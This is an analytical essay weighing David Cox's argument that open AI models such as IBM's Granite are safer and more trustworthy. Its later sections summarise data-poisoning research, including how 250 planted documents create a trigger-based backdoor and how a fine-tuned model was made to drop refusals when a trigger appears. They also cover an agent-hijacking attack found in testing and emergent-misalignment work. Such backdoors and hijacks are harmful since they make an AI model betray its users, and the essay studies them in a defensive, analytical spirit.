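# David Cox's case that open AI models are safer and more trustworthy than closed ones

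## What an open model is, and what Cox argued in 2023 and 2024

Most of the best-known developers of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, keep their models on their own computers and sell access to them. Others put the finished model online for anyone to download, and a few also publish the text it was trained on. David Cox, who leads language-model research at IBM, argues that publishing more makes AI safer and more trustworthy, because outsiders can then inspect a model, correct it and run it without depending on its maker. The usual objection is that criminals can download the model too, and that nobody can take it back.

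According to the CV that Cox (2025) gave to the US Congress, he earned a PhD in neuroscience at MIT and worked at Harvard from 2007 to 2019, by the end as an associate professor. His laboratory there recorded activity in living brains and designed computer-vision algorithms inspired by them. In 2018 he became IBM's director of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, a joint venture to which IBM had committed $240 million over ten years, and in March 2023 he also took charge of building IBM's language models. The lab is now the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, which lists him as IBM's vice president for AI Foundations. Cox has a stake in the dispute because the open models he cites as examples are IBM's.

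### What a bank can check, change and keep running

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, while everyone else can use it only through someone who has a copy.

Suppose a bank wants a model to read customers' complaints and draft replies. If it picks a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and the bank sends each complaint to a service run by the developer or a partner. The bank can check the replies and read whatever the developer publishes about how it made and tested the model. It can change its instructions to the model, and perhaps buy some extra training if the developer sells it. The bank can use a version of the model only until the developer retires it, and then has to test a replacement from scratch.

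Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The bank can run a copy on its own machines, so the complaints never leave the building. It can test the model as much as it likes, examine its internal workings, and fine-tune it, which means training it further, for example on the bank's best past replies. Nobody can withdraw the copy, and the same version will still run in ten years, though by then the bank will have to make any repairs itself. Many of these freedoms depend on the licence. Apache 2.0, the permissive licence that IBM now uses, lets companies download, modify and deploy a model without royalties, according to the French report *IBM lance Granite 4.2* from August 2026. Some other developers attach conditions that a bank's lawyers would want to check carefully.

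The bank still can't tell from the weights what the model learned from. If the model handles complaints from one group of customers badly, or reproduces a page of a copyrighted manual, the bank can see the problem but can't trace its cause. For that it needs a fully open model, which the developer publishes with its training data, code and method under a permissive licence. The bank could then search the data for the offending text. In principle it could remove the text and retrain the model, although few banks would pay for that.

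A developer can release a model's weights without disclosing its training data, or describe the data in detail while keeping the weights private. In *Granite Code Models*, an IBM paper Cox co-wrote, Mishra, Stallone and colleagues (2024) complained that even open models sometimes come with too little information about their data, which erodes trust in regulated settings like the bank's.

### Granite, and an interview with little about openness

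IBM's own Granite language models were closed at first, though IBM published a list of their training sources. IBM announced the Granite family on 7 September 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *IBM debuts Granite series of hardware-efficient language models*, 2023). Three weeks later it made the first of the models generally available on watsonx, its commercial AI platform, and promised to protect customers against intellectual-property claims (IBM, 2023). IBM's *Generative AI that’s tailored for your business needs with watsonx.ai* listed training sources that included a large scrape of the web, computer code from GitHub, patent records and medical papers. IBM said it disclosed them because businesses in regulated industries hesitate to adopt models when they lack information about provenance, the record of where a model and its data came from.

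The weights followed in May 2024, when IBM (2024) put Granite language and code models on the download sites Hugging Face and GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence. The models had between 3 billion and 34 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. IBM used the same licence for its general-purpose Granite 3.0 models that October and for *granite-4.2-30b* in August 2026.

On 19 September 2023, IBM released an interview about foundation models between Cox and the journalist Jacob Goldstein on Smart Talks with IBM, a podcast whose closing credits call it a paid advertisement. Cox did not argue for releasing model weights. The closest he came was saying that there would be no "one model to rule them all", which he based on energy use and accuracy. A Stanford group had trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters only on biomedical literature, and it answered biomedical questions better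 than some models with 100 billion. Cox expected tension between vendors selling one big model and vendors offering a choice of tools.

On trust, he discussed bias and fabrication. One translation system had turned a genderless Hungarian pronoun into "she" for a nurse and "he" for a scientist because its training text had the same bias. ChatGPT had written an authoritative-sounding biography of him that wrongly said he was British. He said that researchers at IBM and elsewhere were working on tools to help people audit their systems for bias, but he did not discuss whether an auditor needs the weights or the data until later.

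### The VB Transform talk

Cox set out a case for openness in 2024 at VB Transform, a conference for business users of AI. VentureBeat reported that he opened by calling open innovation "the story of human progress". He then said that companies choosing where to invest should ask how to avoid lock-in, where a customer cannot afford to leave a supplier.

Cox then qualified his case, saying, "Open isn't just one thing." Technology giants, universities and even nation-states were all releasing open models, he said, and some of those releases resembled a binary, the compiled form of a program that a computer can run but a person cannot usefully read. The user gets "a sort of bag of numbers" with no account of how the developer produced it, so others may find the model hard or impossible to reproduce. For the bank, Cox's point means that an open-weight model solves the problem of keeping a system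 running but leaves much of the problem of checking it unsolved.

His second complaint concerned upkeep. Successful open-source software, as he described it, has frequent updates on a structured release cycle and regular security fixes. One version does not differ wildly from the last, and people inside and outside the company can each contribute a small improvement. He called open language models "fantastic" and said that they mostly lack these properties. Developers release a new generation whenever they feel like it, and some release a model and never return to it. (In 2025 he would turn the comparison with software such as Linux into an argument about security. In this talk it was mainly about maintenance.)

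Granite was his counterexample. "We release fully everything that's in the model," he told the audience, adding that IBM had also published its data-processing code, so anyone could see how it had filtered for quality and removed objectionable content. The evidence supports a weaker claim. Mishra and colleagues describe their filters in unusual detail. They kept 116 of more than 300 programming languages, kept only files under permissive licences, removed near-duplicates, scanned for malware, and masked names, passwords and email addresses. But the European Open Source AI Index's *Granite Code*, an independent assessment of a Granite code model from July 2024, found that IBM had documented some data sources well "but not all", and that the model's public repository contained no training code. These gaps contradict Cox's claim that IBM released everything, though his narrower remark about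 data-processing code may well be true, since the missing code was for training. The model was somewhere between open-weight and fully open, and closer to fully open than most.

He also said that this disclosure had not reduced performance, and showed benchmark results for Granite's code model. The paper's figures support his claim, but only in comparison with other downloadable models of similar size. Mishra and colleagues scored their 8-billion-parameter base model at 33.2% on a set of tasks in writing, fixing and explaining code, against 21.3% for Google's CodeGemma, the strongest rival of that size they compared. The figures don't show how Granite compared with the largest closed models.

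The rest of the talk was about companies' own data. Cox described a language model as a way of representing data, and gave an estimate that within five to ten years such models would contain nearly all public information. They would still lack each business's private knowledge. The common workaround, retrieval-augmented generation, looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt, but he thought it made poor use of what a company knows. He proposed that companies find an open base model they could trust, build their data into it, then deploy it and widen its use. The base model had to perform well, and the company had to be able to see what was in it, which many providers would not disclose.

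### InstructLab, the proposed remedy

Open models attract few shared improvements partly because fine-tuned versions of a model are hard to merge. A software maintainer can read two programmers' fixes and combine them, but when two companies fine-tune the same model, each ends up with its own altered set of billions of numbers. "There's no good way to combine all of that innovation into a coherent whole," Cox said in June 2024, in CIOTechOutlook's *IBM and Red Hat Partner To Launch InstructLab for LLM Customization* (2024).

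IBM and its open-source software subsidiary Red Hat tried to get around this with InstructLab, a project launched in May 2024 that had people contribute examples instead of weights. *LAB* (Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2024), which Cox also co-authored, describes the method behind it.

It begins with a taxonomy, a tree that sorts what a model should be able to do into knowledge, foundational skills such as mathematics and coding, and compositional skills that draw on both. Each leaf is one task. A contributor who finds a task that the model does badly adds a leaf with one to three worked examples. For the bank, these could be three sample replies to a complaint about a late mortgage payment. According to RedMonk's *InstructLab* (2024), the contributor submits a structured text file and a second file recording who created the content and where it came from.

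Three examples are far too few to train on, so a second model, the teacher, writes many new questions in the same style and discards the unsuitable ones. It then writes answers, grades each question and answer pair from 1 to 3, and throws out the bad ones. If the contribution is knowledge rather than a skill, the contributor also supplies documents, and the teacher has to base its answers on them and then check that it has done so. Because the same model writes and grades the work, a mistake it cannot recognise will pass. Sudalairaj and colleagues used Mixtral, an open model, as the teacher, partly because the terms of proprietary models such as GPT-4 typically forbid using them to improve other models.

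Retraining comes last and happens in phases, because a model can lose old material as it learns new material. Sudalairaj and colleagues trained first on about 630,000 samples with short answers, then on 230,000 that included longer ones, and finally on 550,000 samples of compositional skills, mixing in earlier material as they went. The resulting models were competitive on several benchmarks with models trained on examples written by humans or GPT-4. Cox told the VB Transform audience that the cycle could take one day, whereas developers' release cycles usually lasted about a year.

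Cox offered InstructLab both as a "genuinely open-source contribution model", in which strangers improve a shared model together, and as a way for a company to build its private knowledge into its own model. These purposes conflict, since no bank will post its private knowledge to a public repository. RedMonk, an analyst firm that counts IBM and Red Hat among its clients, also saw a difficulty with public contributions, because the industry had decades of practice in managing the ownership of contributed code but no clear equivalent for contributed knowledge.

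Private use of InstructLab has lasted better than community contribution. At the launch, Red Hat (2024) promised regular releases of models built from community contributions, with IBM supplying the computing for frequent retraining. On 2 September 2025, InstructLab announced it would split into separate components and serve mainly as a toolkit for tuning models. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, still listed the core repository as active in mid-January 2026. By June, the core, taxonomy and community repositories were all public archives, which people can read and copy but no longer contribute to. Red Hat still listed a commercial InstructLab service on IBM Cloud in March 2026.

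This is awkward for the 2024 talk, in which Cox faulted other developers for releasing a model and never coming back to it. An open licence keeps the code available to users, as it has with InstructLab, but doesn't protect them if the maintainer loses interest. Cox still wants AI to work more like software, but by 2026 he was looking to a different approach. In IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*, he described Mellea, a programming layer in which people contribute code that calls a model and checks its output, for instance for invented facts.

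### A case made to buyers

In 2024 Cox was speaking to people who buy AI for companies, and his case focused on concerns that fit that audience, mainly lock-in, adapting a model to the company's own work, and knowing what is in it. Other IBM executives sold Granite in similar terms. Ritika Gunnar, IBM's general manager for data and AI, named cost, transparency and governance when she spoke to reporters that October, according to CIO Dive. IBM can afford to give the weights away because it earns money from the platforms and consulting that companies use to adapt models. This commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, since a bank is better placed with a model file that it owns.

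Cox barely discussed safety in the sense of preventing misuse. In VentureBeat's account, his only remark about harm concerns filtering objectionable content out of the training data. The two papers he co-authored go slightly further. One describes a malware scan, and the other describes instructing the teacher model to reject dangerous answers. These measures shape the model IBM releases, but they don't constrain anyone who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them for something IBM never intended.

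## 2025: outside scrutiny and shared control

In 2025 Cox took his case beyond companies looking to buy AI. He spoke to a technology journalist in March, a Senate subcommittee in July and a House subcommittee in September. He still raised the problem of lock-in, but now also argued that openness could help make AI secure and keep control of it from being concentrated in a few hands.

### The Deep View interview

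Ian Krietzberg, then editor-in-chief of the newsletter The Deep View, interviewed Cox at the HumanX conference in Las Vegas. Much of the conversation was about brains, which Cox used to study, before it turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. "I don't know that I really want an independent entity with its own goals," Cox said. He wanted tools, which he traced back to the first proto-human who picked up a rock and bashed something with it.

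Cox found talk of AGI distracting for practical reasons. Engineers building a tool can write down what it must do and which errors they will accept, but he had no idea what the specification for a "Digital God" would be. He also thought that belief in a superintelligence makes users careless. Language models write fluently while getting facts and reasoning wrong, and people miss the errors because they expect intelligence "to come all in one package". His example was Eliza, an early chatbot that some people took for a breakthrough at the time, though it mostly turned users' statements back into questions. Someone who thinks of a model as software will limit what it does and check its output, perhaps with a second "guardrail" model to catch problems.

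This is good advice for a bank that wants help with complaints, but it's less clear that calling AI a tool settles much about more capable systems. In *IBM CEO*, an article for Fortune, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna (2026), described a test in which IBM simultaneously ran 3,000 AI agents, which are models that work through many steps of a task on their own. He warned that the cost of a single request can vary from two cents to two dollars, depending on how the system reaches its answer. Without controls, he wrote, nobody in the company is deciding what the work costs: "The machine is." Like Cox, Krishna wants software around the model to keep it in bounds. But a company that needs such controls has a tool whose behaviour it can't fully predict, which is a mild version of the worry Cox dismissed as science fiction.

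Cox also said that calling a technology so dangerous that only a few may control it "can lead to regulatory capture". He declined to comment on anyone's motives, though he called the shift of attention "suspicious at some level". He proposed regulating "the use, not the technology intrinsically".

### The testimony to Congress

The Senate hearing on 30 July 2025 was about AI in capital and insurance markets. Senator Mike Rounds reintroduced a bill to let financial firms test AI projects without expecting retroactive enforcement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Confront Benefits of AI in Finance and Insurance Markets* (2025). PYMNTS's *Senator Reintroduces Bill to Create AI Regulatory Sandbox for Financial Services* reported that Senator Mark Warner compared the moment with missed chances to regulate social media.

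In his written statement, *Testimony of David Cox* (2025), Cox pointed to Linux, the open-source operating system that runs much of the internet, as evidence that open technology "fosters security, community participation, and innovation". He wrote that regulators, academics and companies can inspect, improve and adapt open models, and that they rely less on "a handful of opaque, proprietary providers". He argued that the future of AI "should be controlled by the many, not the few." He also called open-source AI "one of our strongest levers" for managing the subcommittee's concerns, which he listed as transparency, auditability, security and cost control.

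He asked Congress to support open AI development and to fit its rules to each use. A model that summarises company filings, for example, should face different rules from one that trades on its own. He also wanted firms to be able to find out what data a model was trained on, what decisions it had influenced and what safeguards were in place.

Seven weeks later, in *Testimony of Dr. David Cox* (2025), he made much the same case to a House subcommittee in firmer words. He said open-source AI was "not a liability" and lawmakers should not put open models at a disadvantage to proprietary ones. But one of his requests became weaker. His September list replaced July's question about what data went into a model with one about whether a firm could test its model for accuracy, which it can also do with a closed model. Elsewhere in the statement, he still said that users deserve to know what is inside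 the models they rely on.

Cox didn't distinguish open-weight models from fully open ones in either statement, although he had done so in 2024 when he complained about developers who release a "bag of numbers". The risks he described to the senators were energy use and cost, undisclosed training data, leaks of customers' data to cloud services, and slow adoption by industry, and he didn't discuss criminals who download a model.

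### Does the Linux comparison hold?

Cox gave Congress little detail on how openness produces security. With open-source software the usual explanation is a chain of four steps:

1. Outsiders can inspect the product.
2. Their inspection finds flaws.
3. Somebody fixes the flaws.
4. The fixes reach the people who use the product.

People can inspect Linux by reading its source code, which contains the instructions programmers wrote for the computer. A model's weights contain no such instructions, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the model will mistreat a customer. Cox conceded much of this to Krietzberg, saying that "just because we build it doesn't mean we understand how it works" and that people could fill encyclopedias with what they don't know about AI systems.

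Researchers who have a model's weights can still record its internal activity while it answers, change that activity, and see what happens to the answers, which customers of a closed model can't do. Soligo, Turner and colleagues did this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They were studying a discovery from earlier that year, that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. They fine-tuned an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba until it showed this behaviour, then compared its internal activity during harmful and harmless answers. Removing the pattern they found from this comparison while the model ran suppressed much of the bad behaviour, even in copies of the model that they had fine-tuned on different harmful data. The result matters to a bank that fine-tunes a model on its own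 old replies, and finding it required access to the model's internal activity.

Outsiders have also found flaws in closed models when the developer gave them access. In 2025 OpenAI gave the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that the centre's staff found two security holes and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day.

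These cases differ somewhat, because the holes in ChatGPT Agent were partly ordinary software flaws in the product around the model. Still, the ChatGPT Agent case shows that outside scrutiny doesn't require published weights. OpenAI chose its tester, though, and a bank with doubts about a closed model has no right to the same access. If the weights are published, the bank, its regulator or a hostile academic can start testing the model immediately, without the developer's permission.

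Letting outsiders inspect a model doesn't guarantee that anyone will do so, or that they will notice what matters. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library common on Linux servers, was in public code from 2012, but nobody reported it until 2014. Flaws are also harder to define in language models. At the Senate hearing, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Cox which metrics could show that AI improves market oversight. In a clip of the hearing on Dailymotion, Cox replied that evaluation is one of the most difficult parts of AI and that each industry would have to work out its own measures with government.

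Linux's clearest advantage over a model is that its flaws are easier to fix once somebody has found them. A programmer can often fix a security hole by changing a few lines, and other programmers can read the change before accepting it. Developers usually repair a model by training it further, which changes many of its numbers at once and may break something that used to work. Even after a neat intervention like the one Soligo and colleagues devised, the bank would have to check that its model still handled mortgages properly.

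Then the fix has to reach users, which doesn't always happen even with Linux. OpenSSL's maintainers published a fix for Heartbleed the day the flaw became public, but two months later the security researcher Robert Graham scanned the internet and still found about 300,000 vulnerable servers. Linux distributors at least have channels for sending out updates, and users expect to install them. The developer of an open-weight model often doesn't know who has copies, and can't recall them or force an update. A bank that has fine-tuned its copy would also have to repeat its own training and testing on the corrected version. OpenAI, by contrast, fixed ChatGPT Agent for every customer by changing its own service.

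A provider that can repair a service for everyone can also change or withdraw it for everyone, which is why Cox's bank might still prefer its own copy. On security, though, the comparison with Linux supports him mainly on inspection. It is weakest on repairs, as he said himself in 2024 when he complained that open models mostly lacked regular security fixes. An institution whose engineers follow the research and maintain their own copy can get much of the benefit he described to Congress, but a small insurer that downloads a model and never updates it may be less safe than if it had bought a service.

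### Who controls an open model

Cox's argument about control holds even if nobody finds flaws in a model. If many organisations hold copies of a model, no supplier can cut them all off, raise the price of using it or decide on its own what they may do with it. He told the senators that this mattered for national security, competition and economic resilience.

Krishna makes the commercial version of the same argument. A discount on someone else's platform, he writes, is "a price they set and can revise", while a company that runs a model on its own machines controls its own costs. In one task in IBM's test, models designed hardware for correcting errors in quantum computers. An open-weight model produced a design 52 times faster than the starting point, for $26 in running costs. A leading closed model produced one 204 times faster, for $299. The closed model cost about eleven and a half times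 as much, and its design was about four times faster. Krishna advises using the cheap model to explore hundreds of early candidates and paying for the expensive one when finalising the chip. A company that did this would depend less on the closed supplier, but would still need it for the work where quality matters most.

"Controlled by the many" is a stronger claim, and it conflates using a model with making one. Anyone with suitable computers can run and adapt an open-weight model, but very few can afford to train a strong one from scratch. Krishna himself calls training "a capital bet placed by a handful of companies". Those companies decide what to build, what to train it on and whether to release the next version. In both statements, Cox approvingly quoted a passage from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan which says that the decision whether to release a model is "fundamentally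 up to the developer". Users can keep the models they have already downloaded, but they have to wait for one of these companies to release a better one.

Some of those few are in China. The Action Plan passage calls for "leading open models founded on American values", but in November 2026 Krishna put China about six months ahead in open-weight models, according to EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens* (2026). For an American bank that leaves a closed American supplier, the best replacement may therefore be Chinese. Neither government could switch off the bank's copy, but the bank would need to worry more about what the developer put into the model, which it couldn't learn from the weights alone.

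The argument is stronger on competition. Cox wrote that open source lets smaller firms and research organisations compete without prohibitive upfront investment. That is plausible for firms that build products on a model, because they can skip the most expensive step. Open source also gives closed suppliers a rival they can't buy out, since the weights remain available whatever happens to the company that made them.

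### Regulatory capture, and rules for uses

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its largest members, bends regulation to serve itself. Cox argues that warnings of catastrophe lead to rules that only the biggest developers can meet, and he mentioned laws that restrict AI "above a certain size". This is credible because a company with billions in revenue can afford licences and audits more easily than a university can, and a rule that made developers responsible for every copy of a model would in practice forbid the release of weights.

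Commercial interest doesn't explain why many people warn of AI's dangers. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, is a university professor. In 2023 both signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it, so the suspicion of commercial motives isn't baseless, but Hinton and Bengio had no models to sell. Large developers also don't always welcome rules aimed at companies their size. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that put safety duties on developers of very expensive models. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. Some of its other opponents feared that it would deter companies from publishing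 model weights, which is closer to Cox's worry.

A danger can be real even if the warning about it is self-interested or leads to a bad law that entrenches large companies. Cox's remark is best taken as advice to check, when drafting a law, who could still comply with it.

Cox himself prefers use-based regulation, because one model can do very different jobs. He told Krietzberg that healthcare decisions are high-risk and that regulators should update their existing frameworks for them. MFDF's *House Financial Services Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI* (2025) reports that when the subcommittee's chairman asked whether AI needed a new regulatory regime, Cox similarly said that Congress could build on existing rules and change them as needed. This makes sense for a bank, because a regulator already supervises how it treats customers, whatever software it uses. The approach is less useful when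 no regulator supervises the user, which matters most for deliberate misuse.

It also moves much of the legal burden from the company that makes a model to the company that uses it. Cox said that rules should reflect each organisation's role in development, so he wasn't proposing to exempt developers. But IBM makes models, and a rule based on how a model is used would often apply to IBM's customers.

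### IBM's commercial interest

In November 2026, Krishna told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that he expected open-weight models to handle 80% of the world's tokens in three to five years, EconoTimes reported. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the forecast is about volume rather than revenue. Krishna has also said that open-weight models cost 10% to 25% as much per token as the leading models, according to the French article *Les modèles d'IA ouvert sont aussi performants à 90 %*. If spending followed those costs, 80% of the tokens would account for only about 29% to 50% of the money.

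That would suit IBM well. According to Fortune's note on Krishna's article, IBM sells the "AI operating layer" he recommends, which is the software that connects models to a company's data and controls who may use them. As models become cheaper and more interchangeable, customers have more of their budget left for that layer. IBM's AI business had more than $4 billion in annual recurring revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Millward's *IBM CEO Krishna* (2026). IBM also benefits from light regulation, and Krishna told IANS in *India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage* (2026) that over-regulation in Europe had left "no ecosystem at all".

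Given this interest, Cox would probably praise open models in public whether or not they were safer, so his praise is little evidence to a senator that they are. But his position as a vice president at IBM doesn't affect whether his reasons are sound, and anyone can check them. For example, a downloaded copy of a model keeps working after its maker abandons it. The same reasoning applies to companies that sell closed models and warn about open ones.

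Krishna reported that the closed model produced the better chip design, and Cox said that builders don't fully understand their own models. These admissions deserve more credit because they cut against the speakers' interests. Other claims need more care because outsiders depend on IBM to confirm them. Cox told the Senate that IBM maintains "full lineage" between each model and the data that went into it. Such a record would be valuable to an auditor, but outsiders can verify the claim only as far as IBM publishes the data or lets them see the records.

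## Late 2025 and early 2026: published training data as a reason for trust

In October 2025, Cox spoke about Chinese AI, which American companies wanted to use but feared losing access to. "Everyone's worried there might be a proclamation that we can't use those," he said, according to Baksh (2025) in *Open-source AI backers share security concerns, urge provenance review*. The open AI advocates in the article asked policymakers not to write separate rules for open and closed models. They wanted governments to track where any model came from and how its developer made it.

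Cox gave a fuller version of this argument about two months later in *Open Source Wins*, an essay in the AI newsletter The Batch. It ran in the issue *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026*, which came out in the week of 31 December 2025, judging by *Readers' highest hopes for AI in 2026, Part One* (2025), from the same publisher.

Cox compared today's big AI developers with Microsoft in the 1990s, which he said dumped free copies of Windows in developing markets to keep Linux out. He said "so-called open models" serve the same purpose. By his description, they were free, but their developers disclosed nothing about the training data and capped how much revenue users could earn. He didn't name any developers. Meta's Llama models fit part of the description, although their licence sets its limit by number of users rather than revenue.

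He also wrote that AI should not represent "the values of only one company", but Granite starts out with IBM's values. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* describes about 80 policies, drafted with IBM's data governance experts, on how the model should answer questions about sensitive topics. For each policy, IBM generates example questions and answers and trains the model on them. Because Granite is open, users can change those values. A bank that disagrees with a policy, for example, can fine-tune its own copy.

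Cox wrote that China and the US don't trust each other's models, and that it can be easy to poison a model, meaning to plant material in its training data so that it later misbehaves. His boldest claim was that "genuinely open development solves that," because everyone knows what the training data was and how the developer obtained it.

### How few documents it takes

A common form of poisoning creates a backdoor. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. A poisoned model could handle a bank's complaints properly for years and then recommend a large refund when a complaint contains the trigger. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, since the testers don't know the phrase.

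Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, a team mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw a trigger. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

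One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, with a more worrying backdoor. They trained a version of Meta's Llama to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether this worked, and raising the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its old correspondence therefore has to worry about its own data as well, whether the model is open or closed.

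The experiments did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the safety training that developers normally do afterwards, and earlier findings disagree on this. Further training on clean text weakened one of the backdoors. The team also did not test complicated behaviour, such as an agent that sabotages its user only in certain situations. Still, one person could write 250 documents in a week.

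### Does publishing the data solve it?

Publishing the data lets outsiders search it, but they still have to find the planted documents. IBM trained its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model on 12 trillion tokens. If 250 documents of the same length were enough for that model too, which nobody has tested, they would make up about one token in 29 million.

Automatic filters help with crude attacks. IBM removes duplicates and scores each document for quality, which would probably catch many pages of random tokens. A planted page that reads like normal text is harder to catch. Souly and colleagues also point to work by Bouaziz and others, who taught a model a response to a secret prompt without putting either in the training data, so a search for suspicious phrases would find nothing.

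Attackers can read a list of sources too. Google cites the risk of poisoning as a reason not to disclose details of its training data, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). This is a fair point about obscure sources, since an attacker could use the list to pick a small website to target before the next model is trained. It is a weaker reason for hiding the use of Wikipedia or a general web crawl, because any attacker would guess those.

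Cox raised the subject because of distrust between governments. A government that suspects a foreign developer of poisoning its model has no reason to believe that developer's list of sources. It could check directly by retraining the model on the published data and comparing the results. IBM puts the cost of the final pre-training run for its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at about $2 million, so a government could afford this check for a small model. But two training runs rarely produce identical weights, so a small difference in behaviour could come from a backdoor or from chance.

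Souly and colleagues note that attackers have to choose their poisoned documents first, and defenders can inspect the data and the model afterwards. When the data is public, anyone can do that inspection. If someone discovered in 2027 that a group had been planting documents on a certain forum, anyone could check whether a fully open model had been trained on them, while users of other models would have to ask the developer and trust the answer. Cox is right that openness helps with poisoning, but "solves" is too strong, because it helps mostly once somebody has a clue about where to look.

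### How much of Granite's data outsiders can see

Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, which publishes IBM's answers to the index, shows how far Granite meets Cox's own standard. IBM names its largest public datasets, including the web collections FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, and the companies that license data to it. It describes its filters and estimates that 80% of the documents (excluding code) are in English. Because of licensing restrictions, it does not distribute the training data to the public. People can download the public datasets from their original locations and use IBM's published recipe to recreate its filtered web text, but they can't get the datasets that IBM curated itself and kept private. The only outsiders with direct access are the auditing firm Schellman and Red Hat, which IBM owns.

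IBM generated some of Granite's training text with two versions of Mixtral, one of Microsoft's Phi models, and its own Granite models. Mixtral's developer, Mistral, earned no points on the index's questions about data and computing for its 2025 flagship. Anyone who traces Granite's data back therefore reaches a model whose own training data they can't inspect.

IBM can see much more than its customers can. Petros Zerfos, who leads its data engineering for generative AI, told IBM Research that the company tracks "the exact documents used for training" and keeps a record of most of what it discards. Its researchers also avoided websites hosted outside the US and EU, and they check new sources against a list of state-backed disinformation sites. If IBM's account is accurate, these practices should make a successful attack less likely and easier to trace.

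The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that Cox praised in the essay, goes further. Hanna Hajishirzi, a research director there, told Nicoud in *Trustworthy AI*, an interview for IBM from about late 2024, that Ai2 aims to release training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) along with the weights. Researchers have used its open dataset, Dolma, to study how particular texts affect a model's behaviour. Someone looking for a backdoor could use the checkpoints to find roughly when in training it appeared.

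Dolma could still be poisoned. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which Souly and colleagues equate to about 0.27% of Dolma. That is well over a thousand times the share that was enough to poison their largest model.

### The Transparency Index

Cox's best independent evidence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. The 2025 edition scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into a model (such as data and computing), 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles problems. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, then settled their disagreements. The companies could contest the results.

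IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. As Cox wrote, that was 23 points ahead of second place. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, though the researchers had made several indicators stricter and added new companies. The table combines scores from Wan and colleagues with the two scores for Chinese companies in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

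| Company | Weights of flagship model | Who prepared the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Closed | Index team | 46 |
| Google | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Closed | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | Closed | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Open | Index team | 32 |
| Meta | Open | Company | 31 |
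| Alibaba | Open | Index team | 26 |
| Mistral | Closed | Index team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Closed | Index team | 14 |
| xAI | Closed | Index team | 14 |

The five companies with open weights average 50, and the eight with closed weights average about 35. Most of that gap comes from IBM. Without IBM, the open group averages about 39. IBM and AI21 Labs together average about 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average about 30, which is below the closed group. Writer came second with a closed model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) warns against assuming that a company that releases weights will be transparent about other things.

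Alibaba and DeepSeek each earned only 17% of the points for disclosing how they acquired their data, which doesn't fit Cox's claim that developers in China were also "walking the walk". He made that claim just after describing how IBM publishes details of its training data. Both companies release excellent models that anyone can download, but by his own definition these are closer to the "so-called open models" he complained about.

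Their scores may be a little unfair, because neither company prepared its own report. Companies that prepared reports scored about twice as high on average, partly because they used them to publish information the researchers could not have found. To separate willingness to disclose from effort spent on the report, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as weights or terms of use. The gap was smaller on these indicators, with companies that prepared reports averaging 4.6 points out of six and the rest averaging 3.5.

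IBM clearly prepared its report with care, and almost all its answers follow the format of the researchers' examples. Some points were easy to get. IBM earned one for stating that it has no programme giving the general public free credits to test Granite, and another for explaining that a contract forbids it to reveal what it pays one data supplier. These disclosures are honest, but they don't make the model safer. The point for whether outsiders could replicate the training data was also easy to get. IBM earned it despite keeping some datasets private, because the rules require nothing for data that a company developed internally.

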